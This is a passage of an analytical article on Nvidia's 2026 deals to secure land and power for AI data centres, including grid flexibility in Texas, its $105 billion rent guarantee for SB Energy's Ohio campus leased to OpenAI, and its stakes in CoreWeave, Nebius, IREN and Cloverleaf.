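The Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies that the average draw of US data centres will rise by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, just over half of the 98 GW that the Duke study estimates the existing system could supply to flexible users. But the Duke estimate assumes that power can flow freely within each region and that every new user cuts back when necessary. It does not test whether local lines could carry the load. Mughees and colleagues point out that a region with plenty of power can still have little available at a particular connection point, because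 of the lines, the transformers or the behaviour of nearby equipment.

The Duke study found room in Texas for only about 10 GW at the 0.5% rate, less than Lancium's 15 GW pipeline alone. Flexibility could help the projects at the front of the queue, but later ones would have to accept longer cuts or wait for new lines.

*Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (Salata Institute, 2026) summarises a *Nature Communications* paper that combines flexible power use with better siting, so that developers no longer choose a site and then wait years to learn whether the grid can serve it. For now, each connection is a separate negotiation. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that data-centre companies and utilities both want to trade flexibility for faster connections but are still looking for common operating rules.

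### Would owners leave expensive chips idle?

Sceptics object that nobody who has paid for AI chips will switch them off to save on electricity, and the numbers support them. A finished gigawatt costs at least $50 billion. To earn that back in five years, the owner would have to recover about $1,140 for each megawatt-hour the site could use. The Bitcoin mine in the earlier example stopped when power cost more than $80 per megawatt-hour. On price alone, an AI data centre would keep running until power cost roughly 14 times as much, which is rare even in Texas. Standby fees would not change the decision. At the assumed $5 per megawatt per hour, 250 MW on standby would earn about $11 million a year, about 0.1% of the campus's yearly capital cost.

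An earlier connection is a much larger reward. Cutting a 1 GW campus's power by a quarter for 200 hours a year would waste about $57 million of capital cost annually, if output fell in line with power. BNEF put the cost of the delay from the Texas audit at up to $300 million per gigawatt, about as much as five years of such cuts. An owner who would never idle chips for a fee might well agree to do so to open a year sooner. Once the site is running, the owner has less reason to keep that promise, so the connection agreement needs penalties or equipment that lets the utility enforce the cut. Texas already requires new large users to cut back in grid emergencies, so the owner would be agreeing to additional hours beyond those.

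A campus may be able to draw less power from the grid without stopping its chips. In September 2026 Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI formed an alliance to promote flexible data centres. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) includes batteries and generators, along with moving the computing, among the ways to reduce a site's use of grid power. Replacing a quarter of a 1 GW campus's power for three hours would take 750 MWh of batteries. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, they would cost about $190 million, or 0.4% of the price of the campus. A ten-hour cut would need more than three times as many. Gas turbines can keep running through longer cuts, and the 360 MW plant at Abilene could replace 30% of that site's 1.2 GW grid connection, but it would burn more gas.

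Batteries and generators also suit Lancium because it can use them without a tenant's permission. In a Bitcoin mine, the company running the control software could switch the machines off directly. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so Lancium cannot limit their power or pause their jobs without permission. The announcement says that Lancium will use DSX Flex and MaxLPS, but both set limits on GPUs that belong to somebody else. Lancium could write that permission into new leases, perhaps in return for lower rent. Under existing leases, it can promise ERCOT only what its own equipment can supply, unless the tenant agrees to more.

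## The SB Energy campus in Ohio, where Nvidia guarantees the rent

Nvidia can lose only the money it invests in Lancium. In the same month, it took a much larger risk in Ohio by promising to cover part of SB Energy's losses if the company's tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, stops paying rent. SB Energy is a SoftBank company that develops data centres and power plants.

The site is the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around a closed uranium-enrichment plant. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that SB Energy will build and own the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. SB Energy will do alone the work that Lancium and Crusoe share at Abilene. The first part of the campus is planned to have 4.25 GW of IT load, about five times that of Abilene's first eight buildings, and the whole campus 8 GW.

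Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already included SoftBank and OpenAI. The rent guarantees, which cover the first 4.25 GW, could cost Nvidia far more. It capped them at $105 billion, 70 times the investment.

### Why the lease needed a guarantee

SB Energy has to raise tens of billions of dollars before OpenAI pays any rent. Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that the equity may come from SoftBank and a share listing of SB Energy, and the rest probably from project loans and perhaps bonds. Lenders rely mainly on the tenant's rent for repayment. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that AI labs have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their credit standing, so they can't obtain this kind of financing alone. The guarantee lets lenders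 rely on Nvidia for much of the assurance of payment they would otherwise need from OpenAI.

Nvidia's promise was originally expected to be larger. When reports in July put it at up to $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the later cut to investors' concerns about Nvidia's exposure. But if the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, most of the cut came from covering less of the campus. The same terms for 4.25 GW would have meant about $133 billion, so only the remaining $28 billion of the cut came from promising less per gigawatt.

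The $105 billion cap is still high compared with the cost of the buildings. At the campus's minimum cost of $500 billion, the first 4.25 GW would cost about $266 billion. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, which leaves $66 billion to $116 billion for everything else. Unless the campus costs far more than the minimum, the cap could cover most of the spending on land, power and building shells.

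### What Nvidia gets in return

Nvidia has not disclosed any fee for the guarantees. In exchange for them, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, "subject to limited exceptions", according to the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed on 26 August. The report includes the template contract for each guarantee, with many terms redacted. The contract commits the buildings to Nvidia's designs for at least 20 years from the start of the lease. The guarantee can end sooner, but the exclusivity clause has its own 20-year term, so it probably remains in force after the guarantee ends.

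The clause keeps OpenAI's planned chip out of these buildings unless one of the exceptions, which are not public, allows it.

A bank's fee for the same guarantee would give a rough price for the clause. If the fee were 1.5% a year of the amount at risk, and that amount fell evenly over each lease, the fees would total about $16 billion. The first generation of systems should earn Nvidia at least $113 billion of gross profit, assuming $150 billion of sales and a margin of 75%. Exclusivity would be worth its price if it kept about 14% of those sales from going to competitors, or about 28% if the right fee were 3%. The guarantee would also pay for itself if the campus could not have raised the money without it and Nvidia had chips to spare.

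Nvidia expects to sell several generations of systems into the same buildings, although many older data halls already can't accommodate its recent chips. A building that opens in 2028 will have to accommodate chips made in 2040, or someone will have to pay to refit it.

### From a missed payment to a payout

SB Energy will build the first 4.25 GW in nine phases, one data centre at a time. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on its data centre begins. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from early 2028 to January 2029, and the last in 2030. Nvidia does not have to cover a loss on a building until the building is ready for service, so SB Energy and its lenders carry most of the construction risk. The contract also defines a termination payment for a building that is never ready for service, but the published version leaves out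 the amount.

If OpenAI stopped paying for a finished building, the main steps would be:

1. **Default.** The OpenAI affiliate misses a payment or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must tell Nvidia, which may pay on the tenant's behalf but doesn't have to.
2. **Trigger.** If the affiliate is insolvent, or the grace period for a missed payment has run out, and SB Energy intends to end the lease, it sends Nvidia a formal notice. Nvidia gets time to check the facts and pays certain costs in the meantime.
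3. **Choice.** Nvidia can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it sell the building, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year while it pays specified costs.
4. **Payout.** If Nvidia does not take over the lease, it generally pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale.
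5. **Reimbursement.** OpenAI has to repay Nvidia.

Before asking Nvidia to cover unpaid lease costs, SB Energy must use up the tenant's security deposit and a reserve for debt payments. It must also pursue the tenant's parent company, which has separately guaranteed the lease, and claim on the tenant's insurance. Whatever it collects from them lowers the limit on what Nvidia owes.

OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for any payments under the guarantee, but if OpenAI could not pay its rent, it would be unlikely to have billions of dollars for Nvidia. Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that it may not recover the money promptly or in full.

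Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the arrangement to a car lease in which a third party promises what the car will be worth. The comparison describes the payout in step 4 well. But Nvidia says its support also covers defined portions of the lease and power payments, and if it took over a lease it would have to pay the rent itself. So in practice there is little difference between guaranteeing the buildings and guaranteeing the rent.

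### How the exposure grows and shrinks

Nvidia's exposure rises as each data centre opens and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has not published the contract's schedule of minimum values. The table assumes nine guarantees of $11.7 billion each, with three starting in the middle of each year from 2028 to 2030. It also assumes that each guarantee falls in a straight line to zero over 20 years.

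| Middle of | Guarantees in force | Most Nvidia could owe |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | $0 |
| 2028 | 3 | $35 billion |
| 2029 | 6 | $68 billion |
| 2030 | 9 | $100 billion |
| 2035 | 9 | $74 billion |
| 2040 | 9 | $47 billion |
| 2045 | 9 | $21 billion |
| 2050 | 0 | $0 |

On these assumptions, the total never quite reaches the cap, because the earliest guarantees begin to shrink before the last ones start. The guarantees may shrink more slowly than this. If the minimum values follow the balance of a 20-year loan with equal payments at 7% interest, 51% of each guarantee would remain after 13 years, compared with 35% if they fell in a straight line.

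A guarantee can also end early if OpenAI ends the lease in a way the lease allows, provides a guarantee from a bank or insurer with a high enough rating, or reaches a "satisfactory credit rating". It also ends if a replacement tenant reaches a satisfactory rating. Nvidia has redacted the ratings required.

Under the rating clause, Nvidia's obligation is likely to end if OpenAI does well, because a landlord with a creditworthy tenant no longer needs a guarantor. If OpenAI does badly, the obligation is likely to last. The average length of the guarantees is therefore a poor guide to the risk, since those that last longest will be the ones most likely to cost Nvidia money.

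### One default in one phase

Suppose OpenAI stops paying for a single data centre five years after its lease began. An average phase has an IT load of 472 MW and a guarantee that started at $11.7 billion. After five years of straight-line decline, the guaranteed minimum is $8.75 billion. If this equals the present value of the 15 remaining yearly payments at a discount rate of 8%, each payment is about $1.02 billion. This example also assumes that SB Energy gets nothing from the deposit, the insurers or OpenAI, and it leaves out the costs Nvidia pays while it decides what to do.

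| What happens to the building | Value SB Energy recovers | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| New tenant at once, at the old rent | $8.75 billion | $0 |
| New tenant after a year, at the old rent | $7.80 billion | $0.95 billion |
| New tenant after a year, at 70% of the old rent | $5.46 billion | $3.29 billion |
| New tenant after two years, at half the old rent | $3.46 billion | $5.29 billion |
| No tenant and no buyer | $0 | $8.75 billion |

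In this example, a year without a tenant costs Nvidia about $1 billion, and a 30% cut in rent adds more than twice that. Even the worst outcome costs less than the $12.5 billion or more of gross profit that Nvidia could expect from the first generation of chips in a building this size. The comparison assumes that OpenAI had paid for those chips and that nobody else would have bought them.

Nvidia argues that it could easily find another tenant for the building, because companies of every kind use its chips. That is plausible for one building in a growing market. If the exclusivity clause also binds a new tenant, it would exclude companies that want to use other chips, but Nvidia has roughly 90% of the market, so this should not reduce the number of possible tenants by much.

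However, OpenAI is unlikely to default in only one phase. If it could not pay for one of the nine data centres, it would probably fall behind on the others too, and SB Energy would have to find tenants for up to 4.25 GW at once. Demand for AI computing might well have fallen by then, since falling demand is one of the most likely reasons for OpenAI to run out of money. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), a briefing for large investors, makes this combination of risks its main criticism of the guarantee. Nvidia's revenue depends partly on OpenAI, and the value of the buildings depends on demand for Nvidia's chips, so the guarantor and the property could both weaken when OpenAI does. The outcomes in the bottom rows of the table are therefore more likely than they would be for an ordinary office building with a failed tenant.

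### The option on the rest of the campus

Nvidia can extend its guarantees to the remaining 3.75 GW or so, in stages, but it does not have to. If the amount per gigawatt stayed the same, a full extension would add about $93 billion to the cap.

Nvidia's option to guarantee more of the site is valuable only for what it gets in return. Dina reports that Nvidia's exclusivity covers the first half of the site, although Nvidia announced that it would be the exclusive provider for the whole campus. The form of contract ties exclusivity to the buildings under each guarantee, which fits Dina's account better. If that is right, Nvidia can wait until the first data centres are running, see whether OpenAI is paying and whether OpenAI wants to use its own chips, and then decide whether keeping competitors out of the rest of the site justifies another guarantee.

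OpenAI is to be the customer for all 8 GW of SB Energy's campus, but lenders may not finance the second half on OpenAI's credit alone. If Nvidia declined to guarantee that half, SB Energy would need another guarantor, or OpenAI would need stronger credit. A rival chipmaker could offer a guarantee in return for the space, which gives Nvidia a reason to extend its own guarantee even if it would rather not.

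### Who pays for Ohio's new power lines

The campus needs $4.2 billion of new transmission lines. AEP Ohio, the local utility, belongs to American Electric Power, which studied the sites in Lancium's pipeline. Ohio's utilities commission lets AEP Ohio recover transmission costs through a charge on all its customers, and a court upheld the utility's plan against a challenge from the company One Power, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*. If AEP Ohio's 1.5 million customers split the cost of the new lines equally, each would owe $2,800 before financing costs.

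In March, AEP Ohio (2026), SB Energy and the US Department of Energy announced that SB Energy had committed to paying for the lines instead. The sum is less than 1% of the cost of the campus, so SB Energy removes a strong local objection at little expense.

Ohio's state commission also adopted general rules for large data centres in July 2025. The data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they contract for, even if they use less, according to Yahoo Finance's *PUCO Adopts AEP Ohio Data Center Proposal to Protect Consumers*. Under AEP Ohio's proposed terms, they must also prove that they can afford this and pay a fee if they cancel. The obligations last 12 years, including four years in which the site builds up its demand. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for household customers, joined AEP Ohio in filing the proposal. Twelve years is much shorter than OpenAI's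 lease or the 20-year minimum bill that Texas has proposed.

The protection at PORTS-Pike has gaps. AEP Ohio says SB Energy's commitment will "help avoid" higher transmission rates, which is weaker than a promise that they will not rise, and in March it left the details of cost recovery to later regulatory filings. The commitment also depends on SB Energy's finances. Nvidia's guarantees help a little, because the minimum values include power and transmission costs. But Nvidia would pay the landlord rather than AEP Ohio, and would not cover the main loss on a building that was not ready. If the project failed with the lines only partly built, AEP Ohio would have to rely on its own agreement with SB Energy.

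Paying for power lines also does not address the price of electricity, a common worry in towns near data centres. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build 10 GW of power plants for the campus, so it should not have to compete with households for existing supply if the plants open on time. At least 9.2 GW of that will burn natural gas, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet quoted by Universal Asset Owners, which warns that investors would be exposed to gas for two decades. Efficient gas plants emit about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 9.2 GW running constantly would emit roughly 30 million tonnes a year. The extra demand for gas could also raise its price for other power plants in the region, and SB Energy's commitment would not compensate those plants' customers.

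The new power lines may not be ready when the first computers arrive. AEP Ohio expects them to start delivering power to the site in 2029, but the Ohio Power Siting Board must first approve the routes. OpenAI expects its first 800 MW in 2028, so those buildings would have to use power from new plants nearby or the existing network, or wait for the lines. A delay would postpone the chip sales that Nvidia gave its guarantees to secure, but it would not trigger the guarantees.

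## Nvidia's stakes in Cloverleaf, IREN, CoreWeave and Nebius

In 2026 Nvidia also bought shares, or rights to shares, in four other companies that need land and power. Cloverleaf Infrastructure supplies sites, as Lancium does. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN are AI cloud companies, which buy Nvidia's chips and sell computing power.

A stake in Cloverleaf helps Nvidia mainly by adding places where its customers can install chips, whereas an AI cloud orders the chips itself.

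| Company | Date in 2026 | What Nvidia received | Price | Capacity plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 26 January | 22.9 million shares | $2 billion, or $87.20 a share | More than 5 GW by 2030 |
| Nebius | 11 March | A prepaid right to 21.1 million shares | About $2 billion, or $95 a share | More than 5 GW by the end of 2030 |
| IREN | 7 May | A five-year right to buy up to 30 million shares | $70 a share if Nvidia uses it, up to $2.1 billion | Up to 5 GW, with no date |
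| Cloverleaf | 21 August | A minority stake | Undisclosed, reportedly several hundred million dollars | Undisclosed |

### Cloverleaf, a supplier of sites

Cloverleaf is a power developer that works between utilities and data-centre builders, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month*. It started in 2024, much later than Lancium, and raised $300 million that year from the investment firms NGP and Sandbrook Capital. One of its early projects was at Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is now building a Stargate campus for Oracle and OpenAI.

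Nvidia bought its stake in Cloverleaf four days after it announced the SB Energy deal. According to Dina, The Wall Street Journal had reported that morning that Nvidia would probably invest several hundred million dollars. Neither company disclosed the terms. If Nvidia paid $300 million for just under half of the shares, Cloverleaf would be worth a little over $600 million. A smaller stake for the same amount would imply a higher value.

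Public descriptions of what Nvidia gets from Cloverleaf are vague. Cloverleaf's customers "will be able to engage with NVIDIA" on chips, networking, software and the DSX designs, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cloverleaf Infrastructure on Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026). This gives customers an option, which is much weaker than the exclusivity Nvidia announced for SB Energy's campus in Ohio. Cloverleaf's own announcement, printed in StorageNewsletter's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure Forms Strategic Partnership with Nvidia* (2026), presents the investment as a way to help its customers and utilities meet demand. It is unclear whether Cloverleaf owes Nvidia a particular amount of capacity, so there is no known target for judging its progress.

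### CoreWeave

Nvidia was already CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer. It had earlier placed a $6.3 billion order for CoreWeave's cloud infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In January 2026 Nvidia bought 22,935,780 new shares directly from CoreWeave, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*. The price was about 6% below the last market close. The purchase raised Nvidia's stake from about 6.3% to 11.5% (Jander, 2026, *NVIDIA Tops CoreWeave Stake with $2 Billion*).

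CoreWeave (2026) announced at the same time that it would build more than 5 GW of data centres using Nvidia's technology by 2030 and adopt new Nvidia products early, including the Rubin chips. Nvidia would use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and building shells faster. The two companies only "intend" to do these things, and according to the announcement, they may not complete some of the agreements or may change the terms.

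Nvidia had little need for more shares to keep rival chips out of CoreWeave's data centres. Jander notes that CoreWeave's customers already require it by contract to use Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's $2 billion would cover only about 19 days of CoreWeave's expected capital spending in 2026, which is $37 billion to $39 billion. At a minimum of $50 billion per gigawatt, building 5 GW would cost at least $250 billion, or 125 times what Nvidia paid.

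A guarantee from Nvidia, like the one in Ohio, could be worth more to CoreWeave than Nvidia's $2 billion investment. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, and its interest costs for the quarter were $846 million, four times its operating income, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The company was arranging a loan tied to customer contracts at an expected yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds. A guarantee from Nvidia could lower CoreWeave's rate in a similar way. On $10 billion of debt, cutting the rate from 15% to 7.5% would save $750 million a year, or more than $2 billion in under three years.

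Nvidia will probably continue to support CoreWeave after the January purchase. In November CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that most of the capital the company needs in 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. Outside funding had become expensive by then, with some CoreWeave bonds yielding more than 16%.

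CoreWeave has made progress towards the 5 GW. It had 1.5 GW running at the end of June, nearly 500 MW more than three months earlier (The Energy Mag, 2026). By the end of September it had more than 1.7 GW running and more than 4.6 GW under contract, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It aims to pass 1.85 GW by the end of the year.

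The pace CoreWeave needs to reach its 2030 target depends on how the target is read. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) describes the 5 GW as an addition to the capacity CoreWeave already had, but it could instead be the company's total. "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. CoreWeave would need to add about 0.8 GW a year from 2027 if the 5 GW is a total due by the end of 2030, and about 1.4 GW a year if it is an addition due by the start. If CoreWeave meets its year-end target, it will have added roughly 850 MW in nine months, or 1.1 GW a year. That would be enough on every reading except the one that requires 1.4 GW a year.

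About 2.9 GW of CoreWeave's contracted power was not yet running in September. At $20 billion of Nvidia sales per gigawatt, filling it would take about $58 billion of Nvidia systems, minus any that CoreWeave has bought but not switched on. Some of this power may be slow to arrive. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted total is outside the United States, in countries including India and Indonesia, where Global Data Center Hub expects grid connections and permits to be harder to get than the contracts were.

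CoreWeave's November forecasts suggest that a shortage of buildings and power limited its growth more than weak demand did. It raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and capital spending but left its target for power in operation unchanged. Management said prices had risen by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, which customers would be unlikely to accept if they could easily find computing elsewhere. CoreWeave also took some deliveries early, so a shortage of equipment was probably not its main problem that quarter. This is some of the better evidence for Nvidia's view that it needs more sites, although one company's quarter can't show that the whole market is short of them.

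### Nebius

Nebius is an AI cloud based in Amsterdam. It emerged from the break-up of Yandex, the Russian internet company, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

In March, Nvidia bought its stake in Nebius as pre-funded warrants, which can be exchanged for 21,065,936 ordinary shares at $0.0001 each, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026). Nvidia paid almost the whole price in advance, and converting all the warrants would cost about $2,100 more. Investors often use such warrants to get the gains and losses of owning shares without yet holding them, for example to stay below an ownership limit. Nvidia also agreed not to sell for six months, a restriction that should have ended in September.

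Nvidia's promises to Nebius resemble those in its CoreWeave deal. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm that worked on the Nebius deal, says Nvidia will help Nebius adopt Nvidia's latest systems early so that Nebius can deploy more than 5 GW by the end of 2030. SiliconANGLE describes the 5 GW as additional capacity and adds that Nvidia will supply designs for clusters of AI chips and carry out technical reviews.

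Nebius has had no trouble finding customers, but getting its contracted power into use has been harder. In August, Singh's *Nebius powers past estimates as customers race to secure AI computing power* reported that the company was signing larger contracts and raising prices. It also raised its target for contracted power at the end of 2026 from more than 4 GW to 5 GW, according to the investing site Webull. In November, Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that revenue had grown 571% over a year, but that data centres had been delayed.

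Nebius plans to add more than 1 GW a year from 2027. If this means running capacity, building 1 GW a year would add 4 GW by the end of 2030. To reach a total of 5 GW by then, Nebius would need to start 2027 with about 1 GW running or build faster. If the 5 GW is additional, as SiliconANGLE reports, Nebius would need to build faster than 1 GW a year unless it had already added about 1 GW in 2026.

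Nebius's spending plans are large enough to allow a faster pace. It expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). Nvidia's $2 billion investment is about 7% of the 2026 figure, a larger share than at CoreWeave but less than a month of planned spending.

### IREN and the option to invest later

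IREN, like Lancium, started with Bitcoin mining and now uses its land and grid connections for AI. It has sites in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. It also runs its own AI cloud, so it combines the roles of power developer, builder and tenant.

CoreWeave and Nebius received money from Nvidia that they could spend immediately, but IREN received none for its shares at the start of its deal. IREN gave Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million shares at $70 each at any time in the next five years, subject to regulatory and other conditions (Nvidia, 2026). If the shares rose to $100, Nvidia could pay $2.1 billion for stock worth $3 billion. If they stayed below $70, Nvidia would have no reason to buy and would lose nothing on the option. IREN may therefore wait until 2031 for the money or never receive it.

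IREN has a more certain source of money from Nvidia in a separate five-year contract to provide it with cloud services for about $3.4 billion (Quartz, 2026), an average of $680 million a year. Because Nvidia is a reliable customer, the contract should also help IREN borrow, as CoreWeave's customer contracts help CoreWeave.

IREN's capacity promise is the weakest of the three AI clouds'. CoreWeave and Nebius plan "more than" 5 GW by a stated year, while Nvidia and IREN "intend to support deployment of up to" 5 GW "over time", which sets no minimum and no deadline. The companies expect to concentrate on IREN's 2 GW campus at Sweetwater, Texas, about 40 miles west of Abilene, so reaching 5 GW would require another 3 GW elsewhere. The announcement also sets no interim target, so there is no fair way to judge whether IREN was on schedule by late 2026.

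Sweetwater also faces the same political risk as Lancium's pipeline. In November 2026 voters backed tighter limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026). The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia also favour limits. Intrator said CoreWeave expected no effect, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management judged that projects from 2028 onwards were the most exposed to uncertainty over permits, power and financing. Much of the capacity that CoreWeave and Nebius have promised for 2030 would have to open in those years.

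### Why the gigawatts cannot be added up

The three AI clouds plan about 15 GW, and Lancium has about 19 GW leased or in its pipeline. The combined 34 GW may count some capacity twice. If CoreWeave leased 500 MW on a Lancium campus, Lancium would count it as leased capacity and CoreWeave would count it as contracted power, but Nvidia could fill it with chips only once. Cloverleaf's sites could overlap with the AI clouds' plans in the same way.

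The stakes may still complement each other, because an AI cloud that is short of buildings could rent one on a Lancium or Cloverleaf site. Nvidia would then own part of both the supplier of the land and the buyer of the chips. No public evidence shows that Nvidia has arranged such a lease between companies in this group. If it invests on both sides, critics could also accuse Nvidia of funding its own customers, as Bloomberg has already done over the CoreWeave purchase.

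### A further deal in Australia

On 9 September, Nvidia (2026) announced that it was working with IREN and seven other companies, including the data-centre operators NEXTDC and AirTrunk, to expand land, power and shell capacity in Australia. The plan is for up to 2 GW by 2027, in buildings meant to house several generations of Nvidia's systems.

For comparison, CoreWeave had a little over 1.7 GW running worldwide in September 2026, nine years after it was founded. To reach 2 GW in Australia by the end of 2027, the partners would need sites that already had grid connections and probably buildings under construction. Several of them already operate data centres, so part of the 2 GW may come from existing projects. As with IREN's 5 GW, the target is "up to" 2 GW, so the partners may build less.

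### Nuclear and fusion investments

Nvidia also has stakes in companies that want to generate electricity. In 2025 its venture-capital arm, NVentures, joined a $650 million funding round for TerraPower, a nuclear company founded by Bill Gates, and an $863 million round for Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The totals include money from many other investors.

TerraPower's first plant, at Kemmerer, Wyoming, has a planned output of 345 MW, slightly less than Abilene's gas plant, which took a little over a year to build. TerraPower delayed Kemmerer's planned opening from 2028 to about 2030 because it could not get fuel. The reactor needs more highly enriched uranium than ordinary reactors do, and the only commercial supplier was Russian when the war in Ukraine began.

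Fusion will take longer. CFS first has to use a test machine called SPARC to show that its design can release more energy from the fuel than is needed to heat the fuel. SPARC will not generate electricity. CFS plans its first power plant, of about 400 MW, in Virginia for the early 2030s. Google, which designs its own AI chips, agreed in 2025 to buy half of the output.

If both plants opened on time, they would together supply about 745 MW, less than the 1.2 GW that Abilene's first eight buildings can draw. They would open at about the time CoreWeave and Nebius are due to finish their 5 GW each, so neither plant can help Nvidia sell the chips it is making now. Later plants might reduce the need for gas at campuses built in the 2030s, but those campuses would still need land, substations and power lines.

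## What the deals mean for Nvidia's finances and for its competitors

Nvidia may invest $3 billion in Lancium, which is about four days of its profit. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or roughly $720 million a day (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). In the same quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, more than nine times the possible Lancium investment.

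The stake is small enough that Nvidia did not single it out in its accounts for the July quarter, which it filed two days after Lancium confirmed the investment. Nvidia explains the Ohio guarantees at length in those accounts but does not mention Lancium in the notes on investments, commitments and guarantees. American companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and $3 billion is under 1% of Nvidia's $320 billion of assets.

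### Nvidia's total commitments

Nvidia has promised far more money elsewhere. The table lists the commitments in its July-quarter report, including the Ohio guarantees, which it signed in August.

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Orders to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing | $279 billion |
| Guarantees: $105 billion in Ohio, $3.5 billion for AI clouds | $108.5 billion |
| Promises to rent capacity that AI clouds cannot sell | $36 billion |
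| Cloud computing for Nvidia's own research | $29 billion |
| Data-centre leases for Nvidia's own use, not yet started | $25 billion |
| Shares it has agreed to buy | $25 billion |
| Data-centre leases it expects to pass on to others | $20 billion |
| Equipment and other capital spending | $8 billion |
| Total | $530.5 billion |

More than half of Nvidia's $530 billion in commitments consists of orders to suppliers, and only a fifth is guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* treats the whole sum as guarantees.

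Those supplier orders rose from $95.2 billion in January, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The ceiling on guarantees rose to $118 billion, though Nvidia had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That figure probably excludes the guarantees, because Nvidia's other commitments were $422 billion in July and the rise in supplier orders alone would bring them to $533 billion. With the guarantees, the total would be about $658 billion, or two and a half years of net income at the October quarter's rate.

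Nvidia's orders from suppliers help explain why it is investing in land. The company expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter. At that margin, products made from $390 billion of parts would sell for more than $1.3 trillion. Even at $50 billion per gigawatt, the top of the plausible range, those sales would fill at least 26 GW of data centres. Some of the chips will replace older ones in existing buildings, but Nvidia has agreed to pay for many parts that will go into data centres that haven't been built yet.

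Nvidia also owned $99 billion of shares in other companies at the end of July, up from about $40 billion in January. A $3 billion stake in Lancium would be about 3% of the July total. In those six months Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. It spent a further $45.3 billion on dividends and buying back its own shares. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion over the same period, and in June it borrowed another $25 billion.

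The shareholdings have made Nvidia's profits less steady. Gains on them made up $23.7 billion, or a sixth, of its pre-tax profit in the half-year. Most of this contribution had disappeared by the October quarter. If Nvidia paid tax at the same rate as in the July quarter, its income from outside its main business was less than $1 billion, down from $7.8 billion.

### The charge of circular finance

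Critics say that Nvidia makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is by funding companies whose spending returns to Nvidia as chip sales. Bloomberg raised this objection to the CoreWeave purchase.

If Nvidia buys $2 billion of new shares in an AI cloud company, and the company spends all the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $2 billion of revenue and, at a gross margin of 75%, $1.5 billion of gross profit. Nvidia gets its $2 billion back and holds shares that in effect cost it only the $500 million it spent making the chips. If the AI cloud company fails, Nvidia loses that $500 million. Nvidia's shareholders could lose much more, because they may have valued Nvidia as if the $2 billion came from a customer that could afford to spend it again the next year.

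Nvidia's accounts give only a rough idea of how much its chip sales depend on its own investments and guarantees. Its purchases of other companies' shares equalled 24% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Those companies must have spent some of the money on salaries, buildings and other things, so the part that came straight back as chip sales was smaller. But a customer with Nvidia as a shareholder or guarantor can also borrow more from others to buy chips, so the sales that depend on Nvidia's support could exceed 24% of revenue.

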